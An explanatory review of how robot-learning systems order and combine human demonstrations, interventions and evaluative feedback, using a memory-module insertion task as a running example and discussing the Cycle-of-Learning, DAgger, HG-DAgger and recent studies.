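# Scheduling human demonstration, intervention and evaluation in robot learning

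## Three ways to teach a robot, and the proposal to order them

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which robots acquire skills from data instead of having engineers program each movement. Much of that data comes from people. A person can show the robot how to do the task, take over the controls when it errs, or let it finish and judge the result. Many systems combine these inputs, so the trainer must choose which to give first and when to switch to another.

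The choice matters because every attempt on a physical machine uses up time, equipment and energy, often needs a person to supervise or reset the scene, and can end in damage, as *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) proposed a fixed order in which people first demonstrate, then intervene, then evaluate, and finally leave the robot to practise alone.

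### The task and the policy

Pushing a memory module into its slot on a computer motherboard is a good running example because several groups have used it as a test. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the arm starts with the module in its gripper. It must line the module up with the narrow openings at both ends of the slot and then press down. Slightly too much force tilts the module in the gripper, and too little leaves it half inserted. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses a version with a tolerance of about 2 millimetres.

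The robot learns a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. Here an observation consists of camera images and the gripper's position and speed, and an action is a small movement of the gripper. The policy chooses an action about ten times a second. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ denotes the adjustable weights of a neural network. A rollout is one attempt at the task with the policy running.

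### Demonstration: the person has control

In a demonstration the person carries out the whole attempt, either steering the arm with a 3D mouse (a desktop knob that moves and turns the gripper in every direction) or holding the arm and guiding it by hand. The result is a complete sequence of states and human actions. The simplest way to use it is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with the person's actions as the right answers. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, write it as

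$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi_\theta} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \lVert \pi_\theta(s_t) - a_t \rVert^2 ,$$

which means choosing the weights that bring the policy's output in each recorded state as close as possible to what the person did there.

Demonstrations give the robot examples of success before it has moved on its own, but recording them is a lot of work for the person. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, calls this the "maximal burden", since the person must repeat the task until the recordings cover enough situations. The method fails if the person cannot do the task. For a short task, recording can take only a few minutes. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, had one trained operator record 20 demonstrations of the memory-module task. Recording all 20 took 219 seconds with a 3D mouse and 182 seconds by hand-guiding on the same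 control software (averages over five training runs).

Cloning works poorly once the robot makes a small mistake. The robot drifts into a state that no demonstration contains, has no example of how to get back, and makes a larger mistake. Luo and colleagues cloned 200 demonstrations of the memory-module task, and the resulting policy succeeded 12% of the time. A diffusion policy, a more expressive kind of imitation learner, reached 27% with the same number of demonstrations. More demonstrations do not necessarily help. On another of their tasks, flipping an object in a pan, cloning succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

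### Intervention: the two share control

In an intervention, a person watches the robot attempt the task, takes over to correct it, and then hands control back. Taking over can be very simple. In *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026), any nonzero input from a 3D mouse transfers control to the person.

The recording again holds states and human actions, though only for part of the attempt. Most of its value comes from starting where the robot's own policy has led. For example, when a person rescues the robot after the module has jammed at an angle, the recording shows how to free it, which demonstrations by someone who always lines the module up properly would never show. An intervention also shows that the person saw a need to step in. Waytowich and colleagues describe an earlier scheme, by Saunders and co-workers in 2017, that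 used both kinds of information. The person blocked a dangerous action and substituted a safe one, and the learner received a negative reward.

During an intervention session, the person drives the robot for less of the time than in a demonstration and can stop the arm before it crushes the module, but has to pay attention throughout. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) calls this a "human bottleneck", because fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely anyone can train robots this way.

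A robot taught only through interventions starts slowly because, as Goecks and colleagues note, it has to find the desired behaviour largely through its own exploration. Even after demonstrations, imitating a person's corrections may not be enough. Luo and colleagues tested HG-DAgger, a method in which a person decides when to take over and the policy imitates the corrections. It reached 29% on the memory module.

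### Evaluative feedback: the robot keeps control

In evaluation, the robot acts and the person gives a score, marks the attempt as a success or failure, or says which of two attempts was better. The person never controls the robot, so the data contain judgments of the robot's actions but no human actions.

The person therefore only needs to understand the goal. In Goecks's example, a person may be unable to steer an arm with many joints past the obstacles in a cramped space but can still see whether it got through. The physical effort is also low. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered preference questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 31.7 for people who gave corrective demonstrations by moving the arm. Each group had only 12 people and the groups came from separate studies, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but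 its direction is unsurprising.

However, a verdict carries little information. It does not show the right movement, so the robot has to find a good one by chance before anyone can approve of it. If the robot moves faster than a person can react, it is also unclear which action the verdict applies to, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Verdicts also change as the robot improves. A person may praise it on the first morning for merely touching the slot with a module, but disapprove of the same result once the robot usually gets the module in.

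The person may also misjudge the result of this task. Johannsmeier and Narang say that partial insertions are common, and *UniIntervene* (2026) describes the visible difference between a near miss and a seated module as small.

### Reward, critic and advantage

Reinforcement learning turns verdicts into better behaviour. It improves a policy by trial and error so that the policy collects more reward, a number $r(s,a)$ that the robot receives at each step. The quantity to maximise is

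$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

the expected total reward over an attempt of at most $H$ steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later reward worth less and so favours quick solutions. Luo and colleagues give a reward of 1 when the module is in and 0 otherwise. To detect success automatically, a person first drives the arm to produce about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes, and a classifier learns to tell them apart from the camera images.

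A reward that arrives only at the end does not show which earlier movements helped. For this the robot learns a critic, an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on with its current policy. Training makes successive estimates agree with each other by minimising

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(Q(s,a) - \big(r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\,\bar{Q}(s',a')\big)\Big)^2\right],$$

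where $s'$ is the next state and $\bar{Q}$ is a separate copy of the critic that keeps training stable. The difference inside the square is the temporal-difference error. Step by step, the value of a seated module spreads backwards to the movements that led to it. The policy, which in this arrangement goes by the name of actor, then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

The advantage of an action is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the reward expected from state $s$ when the policy acts as usual. Suppose the module is tilted against the slot and $V(s)$ is 0.3. Backing off and realigning, with a $Q$ of 0.6, has an advantage of +0.3, while pressing harder, with a $Q$ of 0.1, has an advantage of −0.2. Several methods use the advantage to decide whether to trust the person's action or the robot's.

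Luo and colleagues ran enough variants of the memory-module task to separate the contributions of the human data and of the learning method:

| Human input | How the policy learned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | 12% |
| Demonstrations, then corrections | Imitation only (HG-DAgger) | 29% |
| None | Reinforcement learning | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Reinforcement learning | 48% |
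| 20–30 demonstrations, then corrections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |

The second and last rows are the most informative to compare, because both had the same number of attempts and roughly the same amount of correction. They differed in how the corrections were used. HG-DAgger imitates them, while reinforcement learning treats them as experience to learn from and improve on. The full method needed an hour and a half of training on the real robot.

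The method fell short of its perfect score when Johannsmeier and Narang ran it as a baseline on their own robot, averaging 88% over five training runs. Replacing the low-level software that turns the policy's commands into motor torques, while keeping the 3D mouse, raised the average to 99%. The gaps in the table are so large that this hardly affects the ranking, but some of the success that seems to come from good teaching evidently comes from good control engineering.

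### The Cycle-of-Learning

Waytowich and colleagues classified human input by who holds control: the person in demonstrations, both the person and the robot in interventions, and the robot in evaluations. They then proposed using the three in that order, so that control passes from the person to the robot as the policy improves.

The cycle starts with several demonstrations, which form a human dataset $D_H$. Behaviour cloning on $D_H$ produces the first policy. In parallel, inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a goal from behaviour, uses the same data to estimate a reward function $R_H$. This estimate is little more than a guess at first, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, twenty good insertions are consistent with both "seat the module" and "bring the gripper low over the slot" as the goal.

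In the second stage the policy runs and the person takes over when necessary. Each intervention adds its data $D_I$ to the pool,

$$D_H \leftarrow D_H \cup D_I ,$$

and both the policy and the reward model train again on the larger set. Interventions also produce a reward signal of their own, $R_I$, which depends on the degree of the intervention. (The paper gives no formula for it.) This signal and its temporal-difference error start the training of the critic, and the policy begins to follow the critic's estimates as well as the human examples.

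In the third stage, the person stops controlling the robot and gives it scores, $r_H$, which further train the critic and the policy and correct the reward model. In the memory module example, a low score for a gripper that hovers in the right place above an empty slot would separate the two goals that the demonstrations didn't distinguish.

The person then leaves, and the robot goes on practising. $R_H$ supplies the reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning updates the critic and the policy. For a new task, the person and the robot start again from the first stage.

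There is a technical reason for this order. Demonstrations can train an actor directly, whereas a critic needs rewards, which come later in this scheme. The paper's pseudocode starts training the critic in the intervention stage, but its discussion of the architecture delays this until the person has become a supervisor. The paper suggests three criteria for moving between stages (a performance threshold, the supply of human data, and a comparison of advantages) but does not choose among them.

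The design depends heavily on $R_H$ because nobody is watching the robot by the last stage. If the learned reward has come to favour a half-seated module, reinforcement learning will train the robot to half-seat modules reliably. Luo and colleagues face a similar risk with their success classifier, and they address it by collecting more examples of whatever the classifier gets wrong.

### Why this order

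Waytowich and colleagues argue by analogy with how people teach people. A teacher demonstrates a new concept, steps in while the student is learning it, and offers critique once the student has begun to master it. They present this as an intuition and cite no research on teaching. The paper reports no experiment. They left a trial with a small drone for future work, and the same group later tested parts of the cycle in simulation.

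The analogy with human students is weak evidence for the proposed order. A student who watches someone fit a memory module already knows what a slot is and can see what the teacher is trying to do. A newly cloned policy has only the movements, so there is no particular reason to expect the same order to suit both.

A better argument for the order rests on how much effort each input takes and where it fails. According to Goecks, demonstration burdens the person most and evaluation least, so the cycle uses demonstration when the policy has nothing else to learn from and leaves evaluation for later. Each stage also prepares the policy for the next. Interventions work better on a policy that already gets near the slot, and evaluations are more useful once some attempts deserve a good one. Unlike the analogy, these claims can be tested experimentally.

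Earlier work had already mixed these inputs. By 2003, Monica Nicolescu and Maja Matarić had drawn on the same analogy in a project described by the University of Nevada, Reno. The teacher demonstrates, the robot practises under supervision, and the teacher then gives feedback or demonstrates again. In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2007), people demonstrated and then criticised the result, which improved a simulated robot's ability to intercept a ball.

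Grollman and Jenkins (2007), in *Dogged Learning for Robots*, combined demonstration with shared control to teach a Sony Aibo robot dog to seek a ball. The robot and the person each propose an action with a degree of confidence, and these confidences determine which action the robot carries out. Teaching has no timetable, and Grollman (2010) explains in *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* that the user stops once the robot performs well enough.

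The 2018 proposal cites none of these three, although Goecks and colleagues acknowledged Dogged Learning in their follow-up the same year. The Cycle-of-Learning added the complete sequence, with all three inputs feeding one actor, one critic and one reward model.

Current practice keeps the beginning of that sequence but has moved the later stages. *Q-OIL* (2026) still starts real-robot training with 10 to 20 demonstrations and continues with interventions by one person. Luo and colleagues collect examples of success and failure before the demonstrations for the policy, and run reinforcement learning while the person is still intervening.

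## When to stop demonstrating and start intervening

A trainer who has recorded 20 good insertions of the memory module can record more, or can let the robot attempt the task and correct its mistakes. More demonstrations do little about the drift into unfamiliar states that makes cloning fail.

### How small errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows the effect in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a linear controller learned to copy the steering. More laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike and included few examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away.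 The cloned player often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where it had no example to follow.

A short derivation gives an upper limit on the possible damage. Suppose an attempt lasts $T$ steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 whenever the robot is off course. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$, and $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$. In the states the expert visits, the clone chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\epsilon_t$ at step $t$, and these probabilities average $\epsilon$ over the attempt.

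Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state like those in the demonstrations. The chance that the first mistake falls on step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that there is no guarantee of anything. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most $T$. Summing over the steps gives

$$C(\pi) - C(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t \cdot T = T^2\epsilon .$$

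One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. Ross and Bagnell had published this bound in an earlier paper, and in some problems the cost does grow as $T^2$.

### Labelling the states the robot reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts with demonstrations and a cloned policy. The robot then runs that policy, and the expert supplies the correct action for every state the robot visited. These new pairs join all the earlier data, a new policy trains on the whole set, and the cycle repeats. (A variant also gives the expert control for some of the steps, and for fewer of them each round.)

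The policy now learns from the states that it reaches itself, so $\epsilon$ can stand for its error rate there. To see what this buys, imagine a series of attempts in which the policy acts first and the expert finishes, with the handover one step later each time. Moving the handover from just before step $t$ to just after it changes only who acts at that step. Let $G_t(s,a)$ be the remaining cost if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up the changes gives

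$$C(\pi) - C(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^t}\big[G_t(s,\pi(s)) - G_t(s,\pi^*(s))\big] \le uT\epsilon ,$$

where $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of states that the policy reaches at step $t$, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost when the expert takes over straight after it. A term in the sum is zero when the policy and the expert agree. When they disagree, it is at most $u$.

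For a ten-second attempt at ten actions a second, $T$ is 100. Suppose the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of no more than 5 steps, so $u = 5$:

| Steps | Error rate per step | Cloning, $T^2\epsilon$ | Labels on the robot's own states, $uT\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 40 | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 5 |

In the last row, the cloning bound equals the largest cost an attempt can have, so it guarantees nothing. The table somewhat favors DAgger because it uses the same error rate in both columns, and a policy may make more errors on the robot's own states, which are more varied than the expert's. In the first row, though, DAgger's error rate could be 20 times higher before the two bounds met.

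The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the expert can recover. If one bad push cracks the memory module, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. The learning algorithm must also have "no regret", which means that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this from a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have. The theorem also requires roughly $uT$ rounds, or 500 in the example, and covers only the best policy found during those rounds.

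In practice the method needed far fewer rounds. The kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting test, where each predicted letter only slightly influenced the next prediction. DAgger got 85.5% of characters right, compared with 83.6% for ordinary supervised training.

DAgger is awkward for a human teacher, who has to name the right action without holding the controls. Goecks and colleagues describe earlier work with a real drone in which people chose the correct actions after each flight, while watching a slowed-down video. It was hard to tell from their labels whether they meant a small course correction or a sharp turn, and nobody could step in during a flight to prevent a crash.

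An intervention solves both problems because the person flies the drone. But it departs from the theory, because once the person takes over, the states that follow depend on the person's actions instead of the robot's policy.

### The quadrotor landing experiment

Goecks and colleagues compared demonstrations, interventions and a combination of the two on a simulated quadrotor drone. The drone had to land within half a metre of the centre of a pad on top of a ground vehicle. The policy received the drone's position and motion and the pad's location in the camera image, and it controlled roll, pitch, yaw and throttle. The person held down a joystick trigger to intervene and released it to hand control back. The policy retrained continuously in the background.

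Four people each trained policies with 4, 8, 12 and 20 episodes in three ways: demonstrations only, interventions only, and demonstrations for the first half of the episodes followed by interventions for the second. Every policy started from random weights and made 100 test landings after training.

| Episodes | Demonstrations only | Half demonstrations, half interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54.00% | 74.75% |
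| 20 | 76.25% | 90.25% |

The combination did better at 8, 12 and 20 episodes, but not at 4. The averages are rough because there were only four participants. Standard errors were about 9 percentage points for each method at 8 episodes. At 20 episodes, they were 2.72 points for demonstrations and 5.63 for the combination.

The combination also used less human data. At 20 episodes it needed an average of 1,574.5 samples, each a pair of an observation and a human action. This was 37.79% fewer than demonstrations alone, which works out at about 2,531. Success per sample was therefore

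$$\frac{90.25/1574.5}{76.25/2531} \approx 1.90$$

times as high. This ratio should not be taken too seriously, because success cannot exceed 100% and so any method looks less efficient as it nears the top. A policy that landed 10% of the time after 50 samples would beat both of these on success per sample and be useless. The more convincing result is simply that the combination landed more often with less data.

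Human effort also falls by less than the number of recorded samples, because the person still spends time watching the drone fly itself, which the sample count leaves out.

Of the methods that used human data, interventions alone did worst, although they used only slightly fewer samples than the combination. The starting point probably matters more than the amount of data, because the person spends the early interventions rescuing a randomly initialised policy from situations that a half-competent one would never get into. Reinforcement learning without human data did even worse, failing to learn the task in 1,000 episodes with all four controls and a reward only for landing.

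This experiment doesn't show when it is best to switch. The switch always came halfway, after 2, 4, 6 or 10 demonstrations, depending on the total. Each total therefore allows only three splits to be compared: no demonstrations, half, and all. Success might peak when demonstrations make up a fifth of the total, or four fifths. Testing this would require varying the split while keeping the total fixed, ideally for each operator separately, since a skilled pilot's demonstrations may be more useful than a novice's. Goecks and colleagues note that a predetermined split may not be the best one, and suggest that the robot and the person could decide together during training when to switch.

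The evidence about order is also weaker than it seems, because no group intervened first and demonstrated afterwards, and none mixed demonstrations and interventions throughout. The results are good evidence for using both inputs and for not starting with interventions on an untrained policy.

### When interaction is worth its price

The argument from compounding errors is weaker than it was in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under fairly ordinary conditions, cloning can avoid error that grows with the square of the task length. The older bound uses the average error rate per step, $\epsilon$, which doesn't show how mistakes are distributed across attempts. An error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps could mean that one attempt in ten contains a single mistake, or that one attempt in a thousand is wrong from start to finish. If any mistake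 ruins the attempt, the first case fails a hundred times as often as the second, even though $\epsilon$ is the same.

Foster and colleagues analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy according to how improbable it considered the expert's action. Training this way limits the share of whole attempts in which the clone ever departs from the expert. With $n$ demonstrations, a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies and a total reward of at most $R$ per attempt, the shortfall satisfies

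$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Task length does not appear. For the memory module, $R$ is 1 however long the attempt lasts.

They also proved that no interactive method can improve on this in general when expert effort is measured by the number of whole attempts the expert demonstrates or labels, even if the expert recovers easily from mistakes. In their simulations of a walking figure and an Atari game, longer attempts did not make the clone any worse relative to its expert. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the clone did get worse relative to its expert as the sequences got longer, apparently because longer sequences require a more complicated expert policy.

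The proof assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and that the same network acts at every step. Nearly all current practice fits the second assumption. The first is doubtful when the expert is a person using a 3D mouse, who may see things the robot's cameras miss and rarely does the same thing twice. If the expert is inconsistent, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations. Interaction does not remove this difficulty in general.

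Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help on particular problems, and they construct a two-step task where it does. The expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but a wrong first move is easy to repair at the second step. Behavior cloning has to learn the hard move, whereas DAgger can get it wrong and learn the repair in only a few episodes. Many assembly tasks may be a little like this, since the approach varies but hardly matters, and the final adjustment matters but is simple.

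The answer also changes with how the cost is counted. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labelled states instead of whole attempts. Their algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy, picks one state from the attempt, asks the expert what to do there and updates the policy at once. With $N$ labels its shortfall is at most about

$$\frac{uT\log|\Pi|}{N},$$

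where $u$ is now the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately. Suppose each such label costs $c$ times as much as one state in an ordinary demonstration. The same money would then buy $cN/T$ full demonstrations, and putting that number into the cloning bound gives a shortfall of about $RT\log|\Pi|/(cN)$. Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when

$$c \ll \frac{R}{u}.$$

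In the memory-module task, $R$ is 1. If the worst wrong movement lowers an expert's chance of finishing the job by 5 percentage points, $u$ is 0.05, and corrections keep their advantage until each takes about 20 times as much effort as a demonstrated state. If a wrong movement can break the module, $u$ is 1 and corrections have no advantage. These comparisons are between worst-case guarantees and leave out constants, so they show which conditions favor corrections but not the exact break-even point.

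Li and Zhang then ask what happens when the learner has both kinds of data. Their hybrid algorithm, Warm-Stagger, starts from policies that agree with all the demonstrations and continues with single labels. They compare it with each method alone in an invented world that resembles a walk along a cliff:

- On the cliff edge any wrong step is fatal, while the expert stays on the edge most of the time and occasionally slips onto a safe slope.
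- A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area, from which a traveller who knows the way can return.

A policy trained only by cloning gets no data from the rest area because the expert never goes there, so at test time it drifts in and stays. Interaction alone suffers from a cold start, in which early policies keep falling off the edge and learn very slowly about anything else. The hybrid learns about the edge from demonstrations and then needs only a few labels for the rest area. The quadrotor experiment showed much the same pattern, since demonstrations alone taught too little about recovery and interventions alone started from a very poor policy.

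It also suggests a better rule for switching than a fixed share of the budget. Demonstrations should continue until the policy can handle the states where a mistake is irreversible, and interventions can cover the rest. Li and Zhang simulated a version with 200 edge states. With 200 demonstrated states, many of them presumably repeats, the hybrid still had to explore the edge before it could progress. With 800, it learned much more efficiently than either method alone.

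On four standard simulated walking and running tasks, every method had the same total budget, and the hybrid spent an eighth, a quarter or half of its labels on demonstrations and the rest on interactive labels. When the two kinds of label cost the same, the hybrid roughly matched pure interaction. When an interactive label cost twice as much, a hybrid with a suitable share of demonstrations came out ahead on all four tasks, though that share varied between tasks.

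The expert in these experiments was a trained neural network, which does not tire, and running the robot cost nothing. Li and Zhang also note that a short human correction may cost less than labelling each of its states separately. Their cost ratio is therefore hard to apply directly to a person correcting a robot with a joystick.

### How recent studies divide the effort

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) shifted most of the human effort to interventions while teaching a two-armed robot to hang a shirt, seal the lid of an airtight container and pack a burger into a takeout box. They trained the first policy on one round of full demonstrations. They then collected rounds of interventions, each with the same budget as the first round, and trained a new policy after each one. Demonstrations used roughly a seventh of the human budget for the shirt and about a tenth for the other two tasks.

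The operators followed two rules:

1. Recover, then correct. The person first moves the robot back to a familiar state, such as holding the hanger clear of the shirt, and only then completes the current part of the task.
2. End the attempt once the intervention is over.

Hu and colleagues argue that moving back, as the first rule requires, is easier to learn than the task itself, even though it undoes progress. A robot can hold a hanger in many acceptable places before trying again, but the hanger is inside the collar in only a narrow range of positions. A robot that can back off reliably also gets more than one try. If each try at the collar succeeds 60% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of success within three tries is $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94%.

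The second rule is closely related to DAgger's requirement that labels be for states the robot reaches itself. After a person has inserted the hanger, the robot starts the next part of the task from a position it might never have reached alone. Collecting data from there uses up the budget without necessarily fixing the robot's own errors, and stopping there leaves more of the budget for the earlier steps it still gets wrong.

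The shirt policy succeeded in 78.3% of attempts after 5 hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours. The robots, policies and shirts differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the two rules. Hu and colleagues also trained on full demonstrations alone with their own robot, and their method was at least twice as data-efficient. The shirt was the only real-world task on which they made that comparison, because of the resources it required. Their method also did better than HG-DAgger, in which operators simply continue the task from wherever the robot has gone wrong.

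Experiments on a simulated assembly task tested the rules separately. Operators recorded three to ten frames of correction for each frame of recovery without the first rule, and between one and two with it. Ending the attempt after an intervention also gave better results than letting it continue, for the same amount of data.

The human budget understates the effort the method requires because it leaves out attempts that succeed without help. These attempts are still added to the training data, and someone had to be ready to step in during each one. As the policy improves, this uncounted watching takes up more of the session.

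Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that Collaborate*, used most of their recordings for demonstrations. They trained two mobile robots to handle shared objects in tasks such as spreading a tablecloth or carrying a painting. Robot A first learned from 56 demonstrations with a cooperative human partner. Robot B then learned from 80 demonstrations alongside the trained robot A. Finally, the two robots worked together while a person corrected robot A in 24 further attempts. In the comparison condition, robot A had 80 demonstrations and no corrections, so both conditions used 80 recordings per robot.

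| Task | 80 demonstrations | 56 demonstrations, 24 corrected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading a bed throw | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Spreading a tablecloth | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Collecting laundry | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Carrying a painting | 46.7% | 56.7% |

Replacing 24 demonstrations with corrected attempts helped on every task. The person was in control for only 7.8% to 12.5% of each corrected attempt, a total of about two and a half to six minutes per task. The corrections mainly taught robot A to wait when its partner fell behind. With the bed throw, the robots waited or yielded properly on 68.3% of occasions, up from 35.0%, while their general timing hardly changed. Demonstrations with a cooperative human could not have taught this, because such a partner does not fall behind the way robot B does.

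Like the half-and-half split for the quadrotor, the 56/24 split was not compared with any other. Qiu and colleagues believe more corrections would further improve recovery, but warn that too many could make the robot wait unnecessarily.

These shares cannot be averaged into a recommendation because they are shares of episodes in one study, recorded frames in another and whole attempts in a third. Twenty-four attempts with a few seconds of correction each contribute much less than 24 demonstrations. The tasks also differ in how capable the first policy must be before corrections help. Hanging a shirt, for example, has five parts, and a policy can benefit from corrections on the first part long before it can do the last.

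### Choosing which failures to correct

A trainer who has switched to corrections can still waste them by fixing the same mistake repeatedly. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) divides the remaining budget by type of failure. The system runs the policy from many starting positions and collects the failures. For each failure, it finds when the policy first became unreliable, defined as the first step at which the policy's loss stays above a threshold for several steps in a row. It describes that moment with a few numbers, including the object's position and rotation, the distance from the gripper to the object, and how far the attempt had progressed.

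The system groups failures with similar descriptions. It then chooses one of the largest groups, favoring severe errors and giving lower priority to failure types it has recently addressed. Language models then write a request for a demonstration, which may resume from a recorded failure or start from a new position that represents several of them. Before the request reaches the expert, a checker confirms that the robot can reach the position and that the policy does not already succeed from there. The expert demonstrates, the policy retrains from scratch and the next round begins.

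Khanal and colleagues compared this with methods that correct whichever failure happened to trigger the request. They used five simulated tasks, each with two kinds of observation. With 20 new demonstrations, DISEIL had the highest average success in all ten settings, including one tie. The margin over the best alternative averaged 2.80 percentage points. They repeated three of the settings with smaller and larger budgets:

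| New demonstrations | Average margin over the best alternative |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.07 points |
| 20 | 2.87 points |
| 40 | 2.83 points |

Many demonstrations will eventually cover every weakness even if they are chosen carelessly, but when there are only ten, using four on the same mistake leaves just six for all the others. When the researchers removed the grouping and always corrected the failure with the highest loss, success fell by 4.37 points, more than for any other change. The problem was probably repetition, because the individual demonstrations were about as informative as before, judging by the policy's loss on them before retraining. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test used only one run in each of three settings.

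All five tasks were run in simulation, where the exact position of every object is available. Software played the expert in four of them, and in the fifth a person taught a policy to move around a 5 × 5 grid. Khanal and colleagues also count demonstrations rather than the expert's time. The demonstrations they request start earlier in the attempt than an ordinary correction would, so each may take the expert longer.

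The preparation for the experiment suggests that the right time to switch depends on the task. The goal was for each policy to succeed about half the time before the targeted demonstrations began, so that it failed often enough to show patterns but still had room to improve. Reaching roughly that level took 4 demonstrations for opening a door, 8 for lifting an object, 12 for wiping a surface and 20 for pushing a T-shaped block or crossing the grid. Always switching after 10 demonstrations would have been too late for opening the door and too early for pushing the block.

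## Who takes control during an attempt, and who gives it back

Each intervention begins with a decision to take control from the robot and ends with a decision to give it back. In human-gated methods, the person makes both decisions. In robot-gated methods, the robot measures something about its situation, such as its policy's uncertainty, and signals for help when the measurement crosses a threshold.

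Under a human gate, the person has to watch every attempt from start to finish. A robot gate frees the person to do something else, but any mistake the robot fails to detect goes uncorrected.

### When the person decides

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, set out the standard human-gated method. At each step the action is

$$a_t = g_t\,\pi_H(x_t) + (1-g_t)\,\pi(o_t),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the person, $\pi$ is the robot's policy, and $g_t$ is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise. The person acts on the full situation $x_t$, and the robot only on its observation $o_t$. When the robot strays into a state that looks unsafe, the person takes over, steers back to a safe one and lets go. Only the person's own actions join the training data, and the policy retrains after each batch of attempts.

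The method is designed to give the person uninterrupted control. In the variant of DAgger that Kelly and colleagues used for comparison, a weighted coin toss at every step decides whether the expert or the robot acts. This doesn't affect a software expert, but a person turning a steering wheel that works only some of the time perceives a lag and tends to overcorrect. The exaggerated movements then enter the training data as examples of correct steering.

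The test task was to weave a car between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 recorded actions, then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in the later rounds as the robot's share of control grew. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road in the first 5,000 samples. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and cloning had one collision and six departures. These counts are too small to show a difference between HG-DAgger and DAgger, and Kelly and colleagues treat them only as a reason for further tests.

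Human gating requires someone who can spot danger and react in time. Kelly and colleagues rule the method out for tasks where people can't do this. It is still common on robot arms, which move slowly enough for a person to react.

The car experiment also produced a threshold that a robot could use to decide when to ask for help. At each takeover, the system recorded how much several networks trained on the same data disagreed about the next action. The threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers. When the finished policy started from states with disagreement above the threshold, it collided about 12 times as often per metre as from states below it, and left the road about 20 times as often. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy.

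### Asking when confidence is low

Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, an article that first appeared in a journal in 2009, had a robot choose among a few fixed actions, using a classifier that also gives its confidence in each choice. The robot stops and asks for the right action in two situations:

- The current state is far from anything in the training data. The limit is three times the average distance between a recorded state and its nearest neighbour.
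- The classifier's confidence is below a threshold. To set it, the system tests the classifier on data held back from training and averages the confidence of its mistakes, separately for each boundary between actions.

The distance test is necessary because a classifier can be very confident in a region that contains no training data but is surrounded by it.

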